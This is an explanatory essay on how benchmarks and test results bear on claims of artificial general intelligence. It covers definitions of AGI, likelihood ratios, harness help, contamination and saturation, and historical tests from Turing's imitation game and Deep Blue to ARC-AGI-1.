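# Benchmarks as evidence of artificial general intelligence: tests, thresholds and the role of the harness

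## What a test result can show about general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. Researchers have never agreed on a much more exact definition. Since 1950, many have instead named concrete results that would show that a machine is generally intelligent, such as playing good chess, passing as human in conversation, or learning unfamiliar games. Machines have since achieved several of these results, but researchers still argue about what would count as general intelligence.

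One such proposal is to count it as a sign of AGI if a language model reaches the chess rating of a strong human player. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It would play through software that people have written for the purpose, which shows it the position, keeps a record of the game and passes on its moves. If a model reaches that rating, what does the result show about general intelligence?

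The proposal is a *criterion*, a result that its author says would show, or count towards, AGI. Its rating is the *threshold*, the level a system has to reach. The software around the model is a *harness*, or scaffold, which sets the model's inputs, memory, tools and permitted actions; people disagree about how much human help it may contain. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A list of chess puzzles with known answers would be a benchmark. Rated chess games are not strictly one, because the opponents and positions keep changing. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) lists contests against people or other programs as a separate way to evaluate a machine, and the preferred one for games like chess.

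Chess ratings mostly follow the Elo system, in which a rating has meaning only through the results it predicts. Count a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Then:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. If a player rated 2,000 meets one rated 1,600, the 400-point lead makes the exponent −1 and the denominator 1.1, so the stronger player's expected score is about 0.91. That is about 91 points over a hundred games, in any mixture of wins and draws. Only the difference between the ratings enters the formula, so adding 500 points to everyone in a group of players changes none of the predictions for games between them. A model rated only against other programs therefore does not automatically have a rating comparable to a human's. The formula also does not include how a player found the moves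 or who helped.

### Three meanings of AGI

What a strong rating would show depends first on what AGI is, and the best-known definitions fall into three families.

One family of definitions concerns paid work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Evidence of that would be systems doing jobs well with little supervision. Few people play chess for a living, so a chess rating is only indirect evidence. Tests closer to office work, such as OpenAI's GDPval, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, also fall short. *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), from the commentator's newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that GDPval grades one-shot tasks, whereas people hold jobs for months.

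Other definitions of general intelligence emphasize breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides general intelligence into ten equally weighted parts, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing. Chess would draw on a few of these at most. The division is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. The paper explicitly defines human-level AI, not economically valuable AI. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has more loosely described a similar idea as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do".

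The remaining family concerns learning. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, given its priors (what evolution or its designers built in), its experience (what it has practised) and how far the tasks differ from what these prepared it for. On this view, the rating alone is not enough. A person who reaches 2,000 after a few thousand games and a program that gets there after a hundred million have the same skill but very different efficiency. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this, but grants that quick learning is at least a manifestation of it. That seems about right, and it is reason enough to measure learning speed.

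A system could satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) notes that a generally intelligent system might be economically useless because it costs too much to run, while a narrow system for protein folding might be worth a great deal without approaching AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used sources from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance but failed under those based on breadth or learning. It could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that machines had replaced labour. The individual verdicts deserve some caution because one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and AI systems have changed since then.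 The differences between the verdicts are easier to accept, since the definitions measure different things.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that none of the three families is really general. Paid work is only a subset of tasks, "cognitive" tasks leave out physical ones such as walking, and Chollet himself calls human cognition general only in a limited sense. He notes that people do nearly as well as possible when asked for the shortest route through a handful of points, but do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb when asked for the longest. Human ability is broad across the kinds of problems that humans encounter. This is a good reason to state the range of tasks when claiming that something is an AGI, but a weaker reason to give up the term.

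### From a pass to a probability

Under a given definition of AGI, a result is a *necessary condition* if every AGI would achieve it, so a failure rules AGI out. It is a *sufficient condition* if only an AGI could achieve it, so a pass establishes that the system is an AGI. A strong chess rating is neither, because many well-educated adults play badly and programs that can only play chess beat all of them. Most proposed criteria are also neither necessary nor sufficient, so a pass can only change the probability that a system is an AGI.

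How far it shifts depends on a ratio:

P(pass given AGI) / P(pass given not AGI)

The likelihood ratio for a pass is the probability that an AGI would pass the test divided by the probability that a system that is not an AGI would pass. Multiplying the odds that the system is an AGI before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a pass. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same.

Passing a test is stronger evidence that a system is an AGI when fewer non-AGIs pass it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 100 are AGIs, so the starting probability for any one system is 10%. If 95% of the AGIs and 50% of the other systems pass an easy test, 95 AGIs and 450 others pass, and the probability that a passing system is an AGI is 95/545, or about 17%. If 95% of the AGIs still pass a more selective test but only 5% of the others do, 95 AGIs and 45 others pass, and the probability rises to 95/140,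 or about 68%.

Failing a test is also evidence. On the easy test, 5 AGIs and 450 other systems fail, so a system that fails has only about a 1% chance of being an AGI. On the selective test, the chance is about 0.6%. The easy test is therefore rather good at ruling out AGI, though poor at establishing it, so a test can be useful even if unintelligent programs can pass it.

Passing several tests can provide more evidence than passing one, but only if the tests are independent. Passing five independent tests, each as easy as the one above, would raise the probability that a system is an AGI from 10% to about 73%. If the same non-AGI systems pass all five because the same trick works on all five, the probability rises only to 17%, as it would after one pass.

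Nobody has a supply of AGIs to test, so the top of the ratio, the probability that an AGI would pass, is a guess based on how people perform. The bottom, the probability that a system without general intelligence would pass, is easier to learn about, because someone may build a plainly narrow system that passes. Anyone who had thought the test selective should then give less weight to any pass, including passes by later systems. This can look like moving the goalposts, which means changing a criterion, or denying its importance, because a machine has met it. The two can be told apart in principle. The revision is fair if there are separate grounds for calling the system narrow, such as its inability to do anything else. If the only ground is that it is a machine, no machine's pass could ever count.

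### Why the same skill means less in a machine

People reasonably infer that someone who plays chess at a high level is clever. Chollet explains that the inference works because nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that would have served for many other things. A machine need not have acquired its skill that way, because its builders can raise its performance with unlimited prior knowledge or training data. Chollet gives the example of a table that stores an enormous number of situations with a good action for each, and responds to any new situation by looking up the nearest one. With enough data, such a table could master any video game, but it would have almost no ability to generalise. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, yet ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it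 within days of its public release.

Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire a broad range of new skills. This is persuasive as a claim about what is sufficient to show intelligence, but skill can still be evidence of it. How a system came to pass a test can matter as much as the fact that it passed. If a model played strong chess although nobody had trained it specially for chess or built chess knowledge into its harness, there would be fewer ways to explain its play without general intelligence, and the denominator of the likelihood ratio would be lower.

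A program can do well on an intelligence test without being generally intelligent if its programmers write a method for each type of question. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes such a program, written in about 960 lines of Perl. It identified each question's type from keywords, such as "number" and "sequence", and then applied a fixed method. For a number series, it checked a few standard patterns, such as arithmetic progressions and the Fibonacci series. For a word-completion puzzle, it went through a word list until something fitted. It averaged 96.27 on twelve IQ tests, close to the supposed human average of 100, and scored above 100 on eight of them. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, with the low scores on tests that relied on language and general knowledge.

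The program also had a lot of help. Sanghi and Dowe reformatted most of the questions by hand before entering them, and for types it could not handle, such as pictures, they gave it the average score of a random guess. They remarked that defining the pictures symbolically for the program might help it too much, which is the same concern that harnesses raise.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, recalled that a small program for taking IQ tests was an undergraduate project, done in a quarter of a semester to show that conventional IQ tests do not suit machines. They explained that people's scores on different mental tasks correlate, so a psychologist can sample a few tasks and infer something about the rest. But a correlation measured in one population may not hold in another, and a programmer can write a machine that fails the easy questions and gets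 the hard ones right. Choosing the tasks that best track general ability in people does not solve this problem, because series completion is one of those tasks and the program was good at it.

Another possible fix is to keep only the questions that machines fail. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare the result to a CAPTCHA, the distorted-letter puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors. Such a test separates people from current machines without measuring intelligence, and its makers must replace it as machines improve. Hendrycks and colleagues take a more promising approach. They test each ability on their list separately, so they rely less on one ability as evidence of the others.

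Language models may be a partial exception to the statistical argument, because developers build them by similar methods from similar text, so they form something like a population. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which models' rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. Among such models, a high score on one test may well predict high scores on others. The prediction is less safe for a model with special chess training or a harness full of chess advice, because that model is no longer typical of the group in the skill the chess test is supposed to sample.

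Psychologists say a test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) divides this into more specific checks, such as whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability (content validity) and whether scores correlate with tests of similar abilities and only with those. Benchmark designers often skip this work. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half had a contested definition of what they measured, or none, and slightly under half reported no argument or evidence for their validity.

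### Human help, contamination and saturation

A harness can change the denominator of the ratio without any change to the model. In the extreme case, the harness contains a chess engine, a program that chooses chess moves, and the model only repeats the engine's choice. Every model that can copy out a move then passes, whether or not it is an AGI, so the ratio is 1 and a grandmaster's rating would not be evidence for or against the model being an AGI. A harness that only displays the board and rejects illegal moves contributes much less to the result. Many real harnesses fall between these two.

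*Contamination*, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a system's training data, has a similar effect because it lets a system pass by recall. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found documented quality problems in 40. These problems included contamination, wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions. Chess games resist simple recall better than a list of questions does because play soon reaches positions that no one has recorded, though a system can still recall opening moves.

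*Saturation* is the point at which the best systems score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues keep it apart from human-level performance, since models can all exceed the human score and still differ measurably from one another. To measure it they compare the best score with the fifth best:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

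saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index approaches 1 as the gap between the top models' scores becomes small relative to its standard error. In an invented example, a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, here about 32, as the effective size of the test. This gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points and an index of about 0.93, which is in their "very high" band. If the fifth model scored 80%, the index would be about 0.14, which they class as low. Because the index measures only gaps, it can also be high when the models all have similarly poor scores. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, since no model has mastered the task.

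Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. That count depends a good deal on the index using the square root of the number of questions. If the calculation uses all the questions on a 1,000-question test, the index for scores of 92% and 90% drops from 0.93 to about 0.09. When they made this change across their sample, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation band. Keeping a benchmark private did not seem to prevent saturation, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, so the evidence is weak.

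Saturation near the top of the scale may mean that models have mastered the task, and Akhtar and colleagues treat it as neutral in itself. But it can make a test less useful as a criterion of AGI. If nearly every leading model passes, and someone has independent reasons to think that none of them is an AGI, then for that person the probability that a system that isn't an AGI passes (the denominator of the likelihood ratio) is already close to 1. A pass by the next model therefore gives that person very little evidence that it is an AGI.

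## 1950 to 2018: From chess and conversation to tests of whole human competence

### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed what became the best-known test of machine intelligence. He wanted to avoid defining thought, so he replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, who sit in a separate room and type their answers, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

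That comparison has no fixed pass mark. If interrogators mistook the man for the woman in 40 games out of 100, a machine would have to deceive them about as often. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Many later readers mistook this prediction for a pass mark, and people now usually quote it as a requirement to fool 30% of judges. Modern versions of the test mostly leave out the man and woman. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes a test in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart.

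Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, yet fail the imitation game because its thinking was very different from a person's. He considered this a strong objection, but one that would not matter if a machine did play the game well. The test is therefore informative mainly when a machine passes, since a failure shows little.

The argument that a pass is strong evidence depends on the range of possible questions. Turing's examples include a sum, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet, and the interrogator can ask about almost anything else. A program written for one subject would soon run out of answers. The game also rewards some things that have little to do with intelligence. In Turing's example, the answer to the sum comes after a 30-second pause and is wrong by 100. He does not remark on the error, but later explains that a machine would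 have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because its accuracy would give it away.

In 1949, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that nobody can check this about other people either, and that we politely assume everyone thinks. He compared his imitation game to an oral examination, in which an examiner finds out whether a student understands something or has learned it by rote. If a machine could defend its choice of words in a sonnet under such questioning, he doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss it as a trick.

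This is a good reply to anyone who demands direct proof of feeling in machines but not in people. But it relies on searching questions, and five minutes with an average interrogator is a much weaker test than an oral examination. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges at an event in London that it was human. Its makers had presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could attribute its odd English and gaps in knowledge to his age and nationality. Almost nobody thought the program was intelligent. Its score met the popular 30% mark, which mainly showed that the mark was too easy to reach in short conversations. The language model GPT-4.5 passed a stricter version of the test in 2025, and Scientific American noted that the result barely made the news.

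### Why researchers chose chess

Copeland (2004) notes in *The Essential Turing* that Turing first described a restricted form of his test, based on chess, at the end of an earlier paper called *Intelligent Machinery*. In that version, a weak chess player faces either another weak player or a person carrying out a chess program by hand, and has to tell which. In the 1950 paper, Turing wrote that many people thought it would be best for machines to start competing with humans at an abstract activity such as chess. Another approach was to give a machine good sense organs and teach it English as one would teach a child. He thought researchers should try both.

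Claude Shannon, the American engineer who founded information theory, made a fuller case for chess in the same year. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950), he admitted that a chess machine might have no practical importance, but he hoped it would lead to machines for more significant problems, such as translation and logical deduction. He considered chess a convenient start because its moves and goal are exactly defined, and because it is neither trivial nor too difficult. People generally believed that skilful play required thinking, so a good chess machine would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their concept of thinking.

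In 1950 it seemed reasonable that skilful chess required thinking, because the ways of playing without it were impractical. Shannon estimated that about 10^120 games were possible from the starting position. A machine that examined one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. He also considered a dictionary listing the right move for every position, the same idea as Chollet's table of video-game situations. A machine using it would play perfectly without thinking, but the dictionary would need roughly 10^43 entries.

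Shannon's practical proposal was to look a few moves ahead and estimate which side stood better. To make the estimate, his evaluation function adds up the pieces on each side, counting a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. It subtracts half a point for each weak pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and takes the difference between the two sides' totals. To choose a move, the program assumes that its opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies to them lead to positions worth +1, −7 and −6 to White, so White plays the first move.

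Searching every line to a fixed depth in this way was slow. Three moves for each side gives about 10^9 positions, which would take more than 16 minutes at one position per microsecond. Shannon preferred a selective program that followed checks and captures further and dropped pointless moves early, as people do. Even this, he wrote, would play rather like a beginner who knew some principles and had enormous energy for calculation but no experience. The program would not learn from its mistakes, so only its programmers could improve it. Shannon had therefore already described a way to play fairly good chess that did not seem to need much general intelligence, though he could not know how well it would work on faster machines.

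Others expected more of chess. In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual work. They had written some of the first AI programs, and they wanted their chess program to select promising moves as a person would. In 1957 Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

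In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program that only played chess would never be able to beat everyone. Programs that could do so would be "programs of general intelligence", and one of them might decline a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He thought that real intelligence depended on being able to step outside a system and look at it as a whole, and that a program with this ability would not confine itself to one game. He described his prediction as a personal opinion that might change as AI developed.

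All of these arguments need two premises. The first is that chess at the highest level requires some ability, such as judgement or abstraction, because exhaustive calculation is impossible. The second is that this ability would also be useful outside chess. If both are true, a champion program is good evidence of general intelligence, because a program without it should not be able to win. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the probability of a non-AGI system passing would be close to zero.

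### How Deep Blue won

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue first played Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in February 1996. It won the first game, but Kasparov won the match 4–2, according to Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. In the rematch in New York in May 1997, Kasparov won the first game and lost the second badly. Chabris's *Brave New Chess World* gives the final score as 3.5–2.5 to the computer. It was the first match Kasparov had ever lost.

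In 1997, Deep Blue could examine up to about 200 million positions a second, enough to get through Shannon's 10^9 positions in about five seconds. The speed came mainly from special hardware. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes a machine with 30 processors and 480 chips built only for chess. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, that IBM had doubled the machine's processing power since the first match.

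Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, credit the machine's success to its complex evaluation function and search extensions as well as its speed. The extensions followed some lines of play further than others. The evaluation function recognised about 8,000 patterns on the board, and the team set most of their values by hand. They took ideas from chess books and added terms to correct known weaknesses of computer players. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin joined the project full-time and played positions against the machine to find gaps in its chess knowledge.

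People had therefore put much of the relevant judgement into the program before the match, and the machine applied it to an enormous number of positions. This undercut the first premise of the argument from chess. Exhaustive calculation to the end of the game was still impossible, but a search could beat the best human player if it went deep enough and had a good enough estimate of the position at the end of each line.

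After the 1996 match, the computer scientist Ernest Davis listed some of what Deep Blue lacked. According to his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the program had no capacity for learning or abstraction. It could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis thought that Hofstadter's speculation had been far-fetched in 1979 and that events had now disproved it. Strictly speaking, they did so only in 1997, since Deep Blue could not yet beat everyone when he wrote.

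Davis also defended the idea behind the speculation. He argued that Kasparov had won in 1996 by looking at the contest from outside, finding the machine's weaknesses and aiming for positions that exposed them. Kasparov then lost the rematch, which removed that example. Davis had allowed for this possibility, and maintained that a reasoner who can abstract could still do far more than one who cannot. That seems right, but it concerns what general intelligence is useful for. Hofstadter claimed that unbeatable chess requires general intelligence, and the rematch was evidence against that.

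Hofstadter had already changed his mind by the end of the first match. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times in a report that The Spokesman-Review also ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He now thought a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, much as one can fly without flapping wings. Ten years of progress in computer chess had persuaded him that the game was a lesser activity than music or literature, which he said required a soul. In a 2007 interview, he admitted that he would not have predicted that such a boring kind of program would defeat a world champion. In a later magazine profile, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he responded to Deep Blue with "so what?" because it explained nothing about how people play.

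### The AI effect

McCorduck, a historian of artificial intelligence, had described a similar pattern, now known as the AI effect, in *Machines Who Think* (1979). Whenever someone got a computer to do something that had seemed clever, critics said that it was not really thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said more briefly that intelligence is whatever machines have not done yet. Hofstadter repeated the remark in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, with "AI" in place of "intelligence", so the book contains both his speculation about chess and a warning about what people would say if a machine succeeded.

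One explanation is that people refuse to give machines credit. Turing noticed in 1950 that critics are not impressed when shown how a machine could do something they said no machine could do, because they think the method is "really rather base". A computer's method is bound to be mechanical, so no success could satisfy such a critic. According to Scientific American, Hofstadter has argued that people try to keep humanity special by downgrading skills once machines acquire them.

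The other explanation is that a success can show that a task needed less intelligence than people had thought. If so, it was reasonable to think less of chess as a test after 1997. This explanation fits the evidence about Deep Blue better. Davis's questions about bishops and checkmate are fair, and a child who had just learned the rules could answer them.

But people drew different conclusions from Deep Blue's play. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, noted that many commentators were hurrying to say that the computer was not intelligent. He agreed, but thought the usual argument was poor. He wrote that saying Deep Blue does not really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane does not really fly because it does not flap its wings. Hofstadter had used the same comparison to support nearly the opposite conclusion. If thinking corresponds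 to flying, the comparison can show that an unfamiliar method is still a method of thinking, but if thinking corresponds to flapping, it can show that the result does not need thinking.

Of Hofstadter, Simon and the philosopher John Searle, only Hofstadter had publicly tied general intelligence to unbeatable chess and then withdrawn the connection. The way Deep Blue worked justified his withdrawal, but his new standard was harder to use because he did not explain how to check whether a composer has a soul. In the 1996 newspaper report, Searle called chess mathematically trivial and compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. He believed that human intelligence requires consciousness, so on his view no chess result could have been enough, and he had no need to change his criterion. Simon kept his criterion too. Deep Blue relied much more on brute force than he had expected in 1957, but it also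 selected which possibilities to discard, and he considered this selectivity enough to call what it did thinking.

In the same report, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the next arbitrary measure would be and suggested the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading Go players between 2015 and 2017. Its successor AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in full in 2018, was given the rules but no evaluation function, and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing tens of millions of games against itself. This method was much more general than Deep Blue's and deserves more credit for it. But each game needed its own training run, and the trained chess player could only play chess. A program could therefore learn for itself how to judge positions in a game and still lack the broad ability that people had hoped success at the game would show.

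### Jobs, kitchens and degrees

The natural remedy was to test so many abilities together that nobody could build a separate solution for each. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, lists several such proposals and notes that none is generally accepted. How well current models do on these tests is a separate question from whether the tests are good.

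Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed the employment test in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). To pass, AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Progress would be measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. Nilsson argued that real human-level AI would necessarily mean that machines could do most paid tasks. But automating those tasks is not obviously sufficient for human-level AI, because a few thousand specialised programs might together cover the same jobs even if none of them was more general than Deep Blue.

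Nilsson saw this problem and argued for general-purpose, educable systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, rather than special-purpose systems. The test is much stronger if one system has to learn each job from roughly the training a new employee would get. Developers could still prepare the system for jobs they knew were on the list, so it would help to choose the jobs after the system is built.

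The employment test is also difficult to score. Suppose machines can do 60 occupations out of 100, but those 60 employ only a fifth of all workers. The score is 60% if every occupation counts equally and 20% if every worker does. Jobs also change as machines take over parts of them, so the list of occupations has to be revised. An employer may need months to decide whether work is acceptable. Counting the workers machines have replaced would be easier, but that number also depends on wages, laws and what customers will accept. Employers often rearrange the workplace to suit a machine, for example by putting a code on every shelf in a warehouse. Like a harness, this moves some of the difficulty from the machine to the people who prepare its surroundings.

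The coffee test requires much less. People usually credit it to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into a strange house and make a cup of coffee. To pass, the machine has to find the kitchen, recognise the coffee maker, work out its controls, locate the coffee, water and a mug, and make a drinkable cup without help. The test is appealing because almost any adult can do this, though few could describe every step in advance.

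A fair trial of the coffee test requires a robot, homes that its builders have never seen, and owners who will let it in. Even ten successes in a row would not be quite conclusive, because a robot that succeeds in only three homes out of four would manage that about 6% of the time. Failure is also hard to interpret, since a robot with a capable program may still spill the coffee if its hand is clumsy. Turing had kept the interrogator from seeing or touching the players in order to separate physical from intellectual ability. A larger weakness is that making coffee is only one task. A company could train a robot in thousands of kitchens until it could make coffee in any of them but could not make toast. As with chess, a specialized machine would then have succeeded without general intelligence.

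The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a broader test, the robot student test, in which a machine enrols at a university, takes classes in the same way as the other students and passes if it earns the degree. It would have to follow lectures, write essays, work with classmates and, in some subjects, do laboratory work. Years of varied assessment would give a narrow program many chances to fail, and the university already has the questions and marking rules.

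But universities designed those rules for people. Examiners infer a student's grasp of a whole course from a few answers, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo criticised the same kind of inference in IQ tests. A machine that has read the textbook and thousands of old examination answers may do well without that grasp. The phrase "in the same way" is supposed to exclude this, but it is unclear how much earlier reading it allows. The test also takes three or four years to produce one result. Developers would want to replace the model several times before graduation, and it would then be unclear which system had earned the degree.

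### Work that its makers cannot explain

The Lovelace test instead measures whether a machine can create something of its own. It is named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Turing answered that machines often surprised him. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci thought surprise was too easy a standard, and proposed a stricter one in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). A machine passes if it produces something, such as a story, through a repeatable process rather than a hardware fault, and its designers, given time to study the machine, cannot explain how it did so from its structure, stored knowledge and basic functions.

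In 2001 this test looked almost impossible to pass, because programmers who had written a story generator could usually trace each sentence to a rule. But the result depends on the designers as much as on the machine. If following a program one step at a time counts as an explanation, nothing passes, because designers with unlimited patience could do that for any ordinary program. If an explanation has to make sense to a person, a large neural network may pass simply because it contains too many numbers for anyone to follow, even if its output is dull. Turing had expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. Such ignorance is common and does not show that the machine is creative.

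A later version by the computer scientist Mark Riedl avoids some of this. In his Lovelace 2.0 test (2014), a human judge chooses a type of work and some conditions, such as a story in which a particular event happens, and decides whether the machine's work meets them. The judge can keep adding conditions, so the test gives a score as well as a pass. This version is much easier to run, but it tests whether a machine can make things to order, not whether the idea came from the machine or from its training, which was Lovelace's question.

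### Universal intelligence

Each of these tests starts from something that people do. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to do without that starting point. In *Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

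Here π is the agent, whatever chooses the actions. An environment, μ, is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The sum includes every environment that a computer program could generate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, so simpler environments count for more.

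In an invented case with two environments, one of 3 bits and one of 10, the weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simpler one and nothing in the other scores about 0.11, while an agent that earns 0.3 in the simpler one and 0.9 in the other scores only about 0.04. To do well, an agent has to pick up simple regularities wherever it finds them. Legg and Hutter regard this as a formal version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

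Deep Blue earns a high reward in one environment, chess, and almost none in the others. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, the formula would give chess a weight of about 1 in 10^301. Legg and Hutter therefore conclude that Deep Blue's universal intelligence is very low.

The measure has no pass mark, and nobody can calculate the score of a machine or a typical person to compare the two. The sum has infinitely many terms, and the weights are a worse problem because they depend on K(μ), the length of the shortest program that generates the environment μ. If you find a program that generates it, you know that K(μ) is no greater than that program's length, but you cannot in general rule out a shorter one. Some of the shorter candidates will run for a very long time without generating the environment, and Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can tell which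 programs will eventually stop.

A more serious problem is that program length depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters every K(μ) by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 10^30. In a language designed with "play chess" as one of its shortest commands, chess would carry a lot of weight and Deep Blue would score as rather intelligent. Legg and Hutter had wanted a measure free of human preferences, but in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself concluded that the measure is entirely subjective because it depends on the choice of language.

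The definition is more useful as a guide to building tests. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed a practical test related to it, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test. A computer generates interactive environments by a set procedure and measures how well an agent adapts to them. The AGI Society notes that the design allows for agents that work at very different speeds. Because the environments are new, an agent's builders cannot prepare a solution for each one, as IBM's team did for chess. They can still study the procedure that generates the environments, so the test is only as broad as that procedure.

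## Since 2019: The ARC-AGI tests, replaced each time systems caught up

Legg and Hutter's formula gives an agent full credit for the rewards it earns, wherever its ability came from. In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, designed a test on the opposite principle, which discounts skill that experimenters "buy" with training data or built-in knowledge. In rough terms, Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills is a ratio:

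intelligence ≈ difficulty of the new tasks mastered / (built-in knowledge + practice)

Suppose two programs master the same puzzle, worth 10 units of difficulty. One started with 5 units of relevant knowledge and practice, the other with 500. The first scores 2 and the second 0.02, although their answers are equally good. Chollet's full definition uses algorithmic information theory, so these quantities, like Legg and Hutter's weights, are impossible to calculate exactly. A practical test therefore has to limit knowledge and practice instead of measuring them.

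Hiding the test questions from the machine is not enough for this, as the program that took IQ tests showed. Chollet therefore wanted tests of what he calls *developer-aware generalization*, the ability to handle situations new to both the system and its developer. In effect, he counts the developer as part of the system. He explains the AI effect in a similar way. A chess program is the product of its researchers' intelligence, and he thinks people who complain about the effect confuse this product with the process that created it.

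### ARC-AGI-1: a new rule in every puzzle

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input.

In an invented example, the first input has a blue shape of four cells on the left and a red shape of two cells on the right, and the output keeps only the blue one. The rule could be to keep the blue shape, the left-hand shape or the larger shape. In the second pair, the blue shape is still on the left but has three cells, the red shape has five, and the output keeps only the red one. Only the size rule fits both pairs. The new input has a green shape of six cells and a yellow one of three, so the solver should erase the yellow shape and leave the green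 one in place.

Each puzzle has a different rule, so remembering one is little help with the next. The puzzles rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from a very early age, such as basic geometry and the expectation that an object stays in one piece. They avoid language and general knowledge. People need about 30 seconds for an average puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

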